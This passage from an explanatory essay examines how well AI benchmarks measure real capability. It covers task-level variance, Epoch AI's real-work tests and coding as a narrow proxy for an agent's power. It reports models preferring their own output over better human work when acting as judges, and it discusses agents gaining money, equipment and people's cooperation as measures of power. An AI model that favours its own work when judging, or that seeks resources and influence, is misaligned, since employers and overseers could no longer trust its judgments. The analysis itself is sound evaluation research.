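Tests can also overstate capacity if people assume that success on one task will carry over to similar ones. In *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction*, Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2025) had older models predict missing entries in 31 datasets on subjects such as medicine and finance. For GPT-4o mini, only 19% of the variation in performance was between datasets, and the rest was between questions about the same dataset. So a company that found the model good at predicting one fact about its customers would have little reason to trust it to predict another. The models' ratings of their own skill, based on a description of the task, were also a comparatively unreliable guide to their performance.

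Epoch AI has tried to make its tests closer to real work by giving models tasks from its own work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the October 2026 version had 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Researchers scored the results against the requirements a human employee would have to meet, and the leading models met 65% of them on average. Hong and colleagues stress that this doesn't mean the models can do 65% of the job, because they may have met the easier requirements, and a person would still have to find and fix every mistake.

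*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported results for six models, including the two newest leaders. None met the standard for employees on any task, though two Claude models reached the level of a paid contractor on one, the analysis of a data center. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2, although the two were roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. An observer who relied on the index would have thought them equally capable of this work.

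No model met the standard on any task, but this result doesn't show how much of Epoch's work AI could do. Hong and colleagues had dropped a simple chart-making task from the October test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If testers remove tasks once models master them, the remaining tasks will always be ones that models fail.

Hong also found that the models preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a problem for anyone who uses a model as a judge. If a company lets a model choose between the model's reports and an analyst's, it may replace the analyst while her reports are still better. Epoch's researchers avoided this by grading the work by hand. The preference may also limit what a model can achieve by itself, because a model that can't recognize a better version may not revise its first one. Hong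 found that the models tended to rely on their first attempts at research tasks.

### How much does code reveal about power?

Success at programming is a narrow proxy for the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes, and it can give a misleading ranking even among intellectual tasks. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that Epoch's overall index put GPT-6 Astra at 166 and Fable 5.1 at 164, but that Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164 on software engineering alone. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on a test covering 11 fields, including law, biology and chip design, but judged it poor at software engineering.

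Programming tasks also leave out much of what makes an agent powerful. The tester chooses the goal, supplies the files and decides what counts as success. An agent acting on its own must notice opportunities, get money or equipment, and persuade people to cooperate. For this reason, formal measures such as POWER average over many possible goals, whereas a coding benchmark covers many versions of one kind of goal.

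It is also unclear whether models that are overconfident about code also overestimate their power over people, which depends partly on what those people believe. A model can state its chance of talking a supplier into a discount, but researchers would need results from many similar negotiations to find out whether its estimates were too high.
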